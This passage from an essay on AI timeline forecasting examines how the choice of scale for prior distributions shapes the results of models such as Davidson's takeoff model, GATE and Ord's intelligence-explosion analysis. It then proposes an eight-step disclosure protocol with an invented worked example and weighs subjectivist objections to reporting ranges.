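The median hardly moves, but the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile rises from about 16 to about 67, so the simulation's interval left out much of Davidson's uncertainty.

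Davidson's model and Bio Anchors use the same prior distribution for the training requirement, so the 10-year difference between their median dates, 2043 and 2053, comes from the equations. Davidson attributes it to higher maximum spending, AI that speeds up research, and the option of using a lot of compute to run AI instead of training it. When the analyst John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth figures, the new values moved the date another 13 years earlier, to 2030.

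### Ranges and defaults in GATE

*GATE* (2025) simulates an imaginary planner who divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research. More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute. The paper lists a range and a default for nearly every input, usually with the reasoning behind them:

| Input | Range | Default | Main basis |
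|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for full automation | 10^33 to 10^41 operations | 10^36.5 | Cotra's distribution |
| FLOP gap, as a share of the remaining distance | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.55 | Weak evidence on early automation |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 50 to 10^8 times today's | 10^4 | Three very rough arguments |
| Substitution parameter | −5 to −0.2 | −0.65 | Estimates for the whole economy |

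Unlike Davidson, Epoch AI expresses the gap as a share of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run so far and the requirement. With the default requirement, that distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude and the gap is 5.9. If the requirement falls to 10^33, the gap automatically shrinks to 4.0, so the impossible combinations in Davidson's model can't occur. But the share's range of 0.4 to 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 4.3 to 8.6 orders of magnitude at the default requirement, which excludes Davidson's best guess of four. Someone who switched models and accepted the new range would therefore have changed their beliefs about the gap, perhaps without noticing.

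The substitution parameter, *ρ*, is the exponent (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli later used. The default *ρ* corresponds to an elasticity of 0.61, and its range corresponds to elasticities from 0.17 to 0.83.

Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks while labour on the other half stays fixed. The combined labour input then grows by a factor of 2^(−1/*ρ*). This factor is 2.9 at the default *ρ*, 1.15 at the low end of its range and 32 at the high end. A uniform prior over *ρ* gives only a 9% chance that the elasticity is above the default of 0.61, while a uniform prior over the elasticity gives 34%. The growth factor is 1.3 at the median of the first prior and 2.0 at the median of the second.

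GATE calculates one path for one set of inputs, so it can be run without choosing between these priors. Users can change the inputs, compare scenarios or load presets, such as the 5th or 95th percentile of every input. These presets are easy to misread, because setting every input to its 95th percentile can put the outcome above its own 95th percentile. If the outcome is the sum of two independent, normally distributed inputs with equal variance, the result is the 99th percentile of the outcome. With four such inputs, it is roughly the 99.95th.

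*GATE* advises users to keep the substitution parameter, the FLOP gap and risk aversion within these ranges, partly because extreme values can make the solution unstable. If a user sees no extreme results, the reason may be the limits of the software.

The paper also gives conflicting values for some defaults. The ceiling on software efficiency is 10^4 in the table of inputs but 10^5 in the accompanying text, and initial spending on software research is $5 billion in one place and $10 billion in the other. Anyone repeating the calculation from the paper would have to guess which values produced the charts.

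### Uncertainty that belongs to the planner

GATE's optional "uncertainty" feature makes the model's imaginary planner unsure how far automation can go, but it does not produce a probability distribution over forecasts. The user specifies several possible paths for automation, which are identical at first. One leads to full automation and the others level off earlier. The planner gives each path a probability and rules out a path when automation passes the point where that path would have levelled off.

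For example, the planner could start with a 50% probability of full automation, a 25% probability that automation stops at 40% of tasks, and a 25% probability that it stops at 70%. The probability of full automation rises to 67% once automation passes 40% of tasks, and to 100% once it passes 70%.

However, GATE assumes that full automation is possible, and its simulation always follows the path to it. The planner's doubts can reduce or delay investment, but they can't make automation stop at 70%. This is a sensible way to study cautious investors, but the 50% is the planner's belief, not GATE's probability of full automation.

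GATE also lets users change some of its structure by choosing whether workers who lose tasks to AI move to other tasks, and whether investors ignore some of the wider benefits of research. Other parts are fixed, including the assumptions that productivity growth from anything other than AI automation is zero and that AI can't raise productivity by doing research outside computing. Epoch AI explains that letting productivity respond to AI would, for many input values, produce growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, which the planner's calculation can't easily handle. The choice of equation therefore rules out some of the fastest outcomes, whatever inputs the user chooses. The paper notes that sensitivity analyses over the input ranges can't fully address such limitations.

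### When the form of the equation decides the outcome

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how much depends on the equation. Many takeoff models make the speed of progress proportional to a power of the current level of AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*q*

Growth is exponential if *q* is 1, but *A* reaches infinity in a finite time if *q* is even slightly above 1. Davidson and Houlden's law of motion has this form when hardware is constant, and *q* is above 1 exactly when their *r* is above 1.

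Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. One example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, which could apply if each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. More generally, the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*), where *f*(*A*) is the speed of progress at level *A*. Whether that time is finite therefore depends on *f* at every level, including those nobody has observed.

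A measurement at one level of *A* can't settle this. Suppose the natural logarithm of *A* is 5 and researchers find that raising *A* by 1% raises the speed of progress by 1.2%. Both *A* log *A* and a power law with *q* = 1.2 fit that result. If their speeds also match at that point, *A* reaches infinity after one unit of time under the power law. Under the other equation, *A* grows by a factor of about 5,400 in the same period and stays finite forever. A prior on *q* can't represent this disagreement because it covers only power laws.

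It also matters whether a model treats growth as continuous or as a series of steps. AI systems improve in steps, and each step takes time for design, training or testing. With *A* starting at 1, the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*² reaches infinity at time 1. With steps of length 1, *A* is only 2 at time 1, and the next three steps take it to 6, 42 and 1,806. With steps of length 0.1, *A* is about 6.1 at time 1. Ord proves that stepwise growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of the steps shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however much each step adds.

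Changing the scale on which we measure AI capability does not remove this disagreement. Taking the logarithm of *A* can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if *A* reaches infinity at a certain time, so does its logarithm. On a scale with an upper limit, however, an infinite value of the original measure can correspond to a finite one. For example, an infinite average time between mistakes is the same as 100% reliability.

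Ord thinks a minimum step length or a ceiling on capability would prevent infinite growth in practice. The distinction may therefore matter less for forecasts over a limited range. Adding training time to Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model hardly changed its results. But training runs in the model could keep getting shorter, so the test doesn't show what would happen if each generation of AI took some minimum time, such as a month.

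## What honest reporting would require

Whatever equation they use, modellers can report which scale they chose for each uncertain input, why they chose it, and what the forecast would have been on another scale. Statisticians, environmental modellers and government agencies already have rules for such disclosures, and AI forecasters could adopt most of them with little change.

### Standards in other fields

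*Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) sets out six steps for scientists who publish Bayesian analyses. Researchers must state and justify the prior, and should ideally show that it generates realistic simulated data (a prior predictive check). A researcher who describes a prior as broad should confirm that it is broad on the scale of the data, because a prior that is broad for the width of a hair may be very narrow for the distance between galaxies.

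The researcher then repeats the analysis with other vague priors if the original prior was vague, or with a vague or differently informed prior if the original came from earlier research. When the analysis leads to a decision, the researcher reports whether the decision would change with the new prior. Finally, the researcher publishes code that runs on other people's computers, with fixed random seeds so that they get exactly the same numbers.

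Kruschke wrote these rules for analyses of data, and notes that the prior tends to matter more when there are few data. In most takeoff models the forecast comes almost entirely from the priors, so the case for testing those priors is even stronger. Prior predictive checks would also be useful, and the physicist's backward run of the AI 2027 model was a similar check.

Scientists outside AI forecasting also often fail to report how their results depend on the prior. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian papers in which 88% did not test other priors and 56% did not give the numbers that defined the prior. Only 11 of the 37 papers reviewed in *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* reported how sensitive their results were to the prior.

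Saltelli and colleagues want modellers to be frank about how they arrived at the uncertainty of each input. They warn that a modeller who gets an inconveniently wide range of results may be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the output looks better. In disputes over regulation, the companies that would face the rules tend to do the opposite and exaggerate uncertainty, while the regulators tend to play it down.

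Saltelli and others developed "sensitivity auditing", a checklist of seven rules for models that influence policy, partly to catch such manipulation, which an ordinary sensitivity analysis misses. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of ranges and distributions as open to challenge by a model's opponents. One of the rules is to find the sensitive assumptions before critics do. The paper gives the example of the economist Nicholas Stern, who turned to a sensitivity analysis of his estimate of the cost of climate change after others had attacked it.

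Lo Piano and colleagues also criticise PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Its organisers publish a standard error for each country's score, but this figure omits the effects of excluding some pupils and of weaker pupils staying away. A Monte Carlo interval with fixed input distributions similarly omits uncertainty about those distributions. For PISA, they suggest varying all the sources of uncertainty together and telling readers, for example, that a country's rank could be anywhere from fifth to twentieth.

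The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has official guidance relevant to the choice of scale. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) defines sensitivity analysis broadly enough to cover the choices assessors make when they express uncertainty about an input, such as spreading probability evenly over a doubling time instead of a growth rate. The guidance lets assessors choose their methods, but they must describe any source of uncertainty they could not quantify. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* puts that description in the conclusion, alongside the numerical result.

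The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) says that someone independent of the analyst must check every analysis, and that the amount of checking depends on the stakes and the complexity. Analysts should also keep a log recording each assumption's effect and reliability, the reason for it, and who made it. A log for Davidson and Houlden's takeoff model would include a separate entry for the log-uniform distribution for *r*, with a figure for how much the forecast depends on it.

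### RAND's call for independent checks

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US policy research organisation, ask for similar scrutiny of AI forecasts. They point out that small teams build the most influential models and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them. They recommend independent replication, transparent sensitivity analyses, and "red teams" to construct scenarios in which a forecast fails. They also want a shared record of each model's assumptions, so that researchers can see which differences in assumptions lead to different forecasts.

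The history of the AI 2027 model supports keeping a shared record. Its forecasters corrected several errors because a physicist chose to study the code, which was no institution's job. Such a record would also have shown anyone moving from Davidson's takeoff model to GATE that the two differ on the size of the effective FLOP gap.

Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report, and that they themselves supplied the outlines, checked the citations and revised the text over many rounds. They describe the report as a synthesis of public literature, so its recommendation is a judgement that four researchers endorse, not a new finding about which checks work. The recommendation is also quite general, and a modeller could meet it with a tornado chart without testing the scale of any prior.

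### An eight-step protocol

A more specific procedure for Monte Carlo forecasts could combine these standards with the lessons of the published AI models:

1. Name each input whose distribution has a shape that rests on judgement.
2. State the scale of each distribution and the reason for choosing it.
3. Fix the quantiles that the evidence supports, and only those.
4. Rerun the headline forecast on every scale that appears in the model's own equations, and on a log scale if the input's range covers a large ratio.
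5. Change the scales of several inputs together, as well as one at a time.
6. Print the lowest and highest answers beside the headline.
7. Say which conclusions hold on every scale and which do not.
8. Release the code, including the settings for each rerun.

Describing and justifying each input takes only a sentence or two. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends giving each prior's mathematical form, its parameter values and the reason for choosing it, which is enough for someone else to reproduce the prior.

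The third step affects the width of the range most, because fixing a median removes much of the disagreement between scales. But a quantile counts as evidence only if the modeller could defend it without mentioning the distribution. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 for *r* passes this test, but their quartiles do not.

Outsiders can check whether a modeller has followed the rule in the fourth step. It would have required Davidson and Houlden to try 1/*r*, which appears in their formula for doubling times. When the rule produces an absurd prior, such as a uniform distribution over a factor that could be anything from 10^6 to 10^16, the modeller should still print the result and explain why the reported range excludes it.

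Changing several scales together can take many runs. Four inputs with three scales each have 81 combinations, which is manageable for a small model. Kruschke's worked example has 27 numbers that define its priors, and trying three values of each would take 7.6 trillion runs. Kruschke advises concentrating on changes that matter in theory or would answer a reasonable sceptic. Sobol indices can help identify these changes, but an input with a low index can still have an important prior, as the substitution elasticity does in Tadepalli's model. The extra runs can also help with checking the model, since Saltelli and colleagues report that modellers who vary all their inputs together usually find errors in it.

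The seventh step must be done separately for each conclusion, because the same model can produce a fragile answer to one question and a robust answer to another.

### A specimen disclosure

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will reach some milestone after its capability doubles *n* more times. Each doubling takes *T* months, so the milestone arrives after *n* × *T* months, and capability doubles 12/*T* times a year. Past progress suggests that *T* is about six. The forecaster has no data on *n* and guesses that it lies between 4 and 16. The model and its numbers are invented, but the probabilities follow exactly from them.

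| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Headline | 31% chance that the milestone arrives within three years (20% to 34% on other scales) |
| Inputs shaped by judgement | Doubling time *T* and number of doublings *n*, drawn independently |
| Scale and reason | Log-uniform for both, because an estimate of either could as easily be twice too high as twice too low |
| What the evidence supports | A median of 6 months for *T*. The range of 3 to 12 months is a guess, and so is the range for *n* |
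| Other scales tried | *T* and 12/*T*, with the median of *T* kept at 6 months; *n* |
| Holds on every scale | Arrival within three years is less likely than not. Arrival within ten years is very likely (89% to 95%) |
| Depends on the scale | Whether the chance of arrival within three years is above 25% |
| A change that matters more for *T* | A median of 8 months would lower the headline to 23% |
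| Not tested | Whether doublings get faster or slower, whether *n* and *T* are related, and values outside the ranges |
| Code | Public, with the settings and random seed for each run |

The range in the first row comes from six runs, one for each combination of scales:

| Probability spread evenly over | *n* | log *n* |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, median kept at 6 months | 20% | 29% |
| log *T* | 22% | 31% |
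| 12/*T*, median kept at 6 months | 24% | 34% |

The scale for *n* changes the result by 9 or 10 percentage points, while the scale for *T* changes it by at most 5, mainly because *T* has a fixed median and *n* does not. If the forecaster had no evidence for the median of *T* either, the results would range from 14% to 42%. The table therefore shows where more evidence would help, and even a rough median for *n* would be useful.

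Changing one scale at a time from the log-log starting point would give a range of 22% to 34%. The 20% figure appears only when both scales change, although the difference is small in this model.

"20% to 34%" shows only how the probability varies across the listed scales when the ranges and the median for *T* stay the same. Readers could mistake it for a confidence interval, but each figure is already a probability, and the forecaster has not said how likely the "true" probability is to lie between them. A summary could put this clearly as "31%, or between 20% and 34% if we express the same evidence on other scales".

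### Does a considered belief need rivals?

A subjectivist, who takes a probability to be a person's degree of belief, could reject most of this. On this view, if the forecaster has thought carefully about *n* and believes the log-uniform distribution, then their probability is 31% and the other figures are irrelevant. The log-uniform distribution gives a 16% chance that *n* is between 4 and 5 and a 5% chance that it is between 15 and 16. The 20% figure comes from treating those two possibilities as equally likely, which the forecaster doesn't believe.

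A forecaster who is unsure about the scale can average the six runs, which gives 27% with equal weights. On this view, the average already includes the doubt about the scale, so the forecaster doesn't need to report that doubt separately.

The subjectivist can also argue that decisions need one number. Suppose a funder will pay for a safety project only if the chance of arrival within three years is above 25%. The funder would pay given a forecast of 31%, but a range of 20% to 34% leaves the decision open. Some decision rules work with sets of probabilities, but they have their own problems. Under minimax weighted expected regret, for example, the preferred option can change when someone adds another option that nobody would choose.

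EFSA's guidance gives this position some official support. In it, Benford and colleagues describe uncertainty as personal and say there is no single true uncertainty for an assessment to discover. They prefer to express uncertainty as probability, and they consider subjective probability suitable for any well-defined question.

Much of this is right. A figure based on a prior that nobody holds deserves less weight than one the forecaster believes, so the forecaster should put the headline figure first and say that it is the preferred answer. But the argument is about what the forecaster should believe, and the forecaster publishes the model for other people. A reader who thinks large values of *n* are more likely than the forecaster does can't adjust the 31% without knowing how much it depends on *n*.

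The argument also assumes that the published distributions represent the modeller's carefully considered beliefs, and in AI forecasting they often don't. Davidson and the forecasters at AI Futures Project adjusted their models' results by hand, and Tadepalli declined to treat the share of simulations that produced an explosion as a probability. These were sensible steps, but they show that the distributions in a simulation can be working assumptions that the modeller only partly believes.

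Even a committed subjectivist has a reason to do the reruns privately. A forecaster who had never thought about the scale may find 20% as plausible as 31%, and would then learn that the log-uniform prior did not express a settled belief.

The point about decisions is stronger, since the funder must either pay or not pay. EFSA has assessors describe the uncertainty and decision-makers settle how it affects the decision. The headline gives the funder a number to act on, and the range shows that the decision depends on a guess about *n*. That matters if the funder could wait or pay for a study of *n* first.

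Some decisions depend less on an exact probability. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AI forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for contingencies without agreeing on how likely they are. This works for drawing up plans but less well for deciding how much to spend on each, because money spent on one scenario is unavailable for another.

### Wide ranges and selective readers

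The ranges could also be too wide to use, especially with broad classes of priors, some of which allow almost any answer. The protocol's ranges are usually narrower because they cover a few scales and keep the quantiles that evidence supports.

Some ranges will still be wide. That means the evidence doesn't support a precise answer to that question, though it may support one to another. In the specimen, the ten-year forecast is much more precise than the three-year one. But a company that opposed regulation could also widen a range on purpose, adding strange scales until it ran from 1% to 90%, and then argue that nobody knows anything. Requiring a reason for each scale makes this harder, because critics can challenge the reason.

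No rule can completely remove the modeller's choice of which scales to list, because a complete list would allow almost any answer. Kruschke accepts that the choice of rival priors can be controversial. Using the scales in the model's equations reduces the modeller's freedom, but the modeller also chooses how to write those equations. A modeller who wrote the specimen model entirely in terms of *T* could leave out 12/*T* and report an upper end of 31% instead of 34%.

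A forecaster could publish the list of scales before running the simulation, so that nobody could suspect the forecaster of dropping a scale because of its result. *Multibridge*, a paper about software for testing hypotheses, similarly recommends fixing and registering the main prior and its rivals before seeing the data. Public code also lets readers add a scale that the forecaster overlooked. Even then, the forecaster should describe the range as the result of the scales listed, not as a bound on what a reasonable person could believe.

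Readers may also quote whichever end of the range suits them. A campaigner could report the specimen as "up to 34%", and a sceptic could say "as low as 20%". They can already do this by choosing between models, or between the low and high estimates in Davidson's 2021 report. Printing the headline and the range in the same sentence at least makes selective quotation easy to spot. It also helps to state the assumption behind each end, as in "20% if every number of doublings from 4 to 16 is equally likely, and so is every doubling time on either side of the median", so that readers can argue about the assumption.

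We don't know how much this would help in practice. In 2018, Benford and colleagues found little empirical evidence for or against communicating scientific uncertainty to the general public. Forecasters should therefore assume that many people will see only the headline, and choose one they can defend without the range.

### Adding a range or replacing the number

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate two proposals. The first is to publish the headline probability together with the results on other scales. The second is to replace the single probability with an interval or a set.

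A subjectivist can accept the first proposal, because the headline probability is still the forecaster's belief and the other figures are facts about the model. Someone who thinks the evidence doesn't justify a single probability can accept it too, because the reader gets the separate answers and can ignore the headline. The remaining objections are practical, such as the computing that extra runs require and the risk of confusing people.

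The second proposal raises a philosophical dispute. Subjectivists reply to critics of single probabilities, such as Halpern, that a person who has to act will behave as if some probability were correct, and might as well state it. The two sides would give the funder different advice. If the threshold for paying is 25%, a subjectivist with a probability of 31% recommends paying. Someone whose belief is the whole range from 20% to 34% needs a further rule, such as one that limits regret, because the threshold falls inside that range.

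EFSA lets its assessors choose whether to report a probability, a distribution or bounds, as long as the form suits the decision-makers and any relevant law. AI forecasters could be equally flexible, since publishing 31% along with the six runs serves both readers who want a single figure and those who want to see each result.
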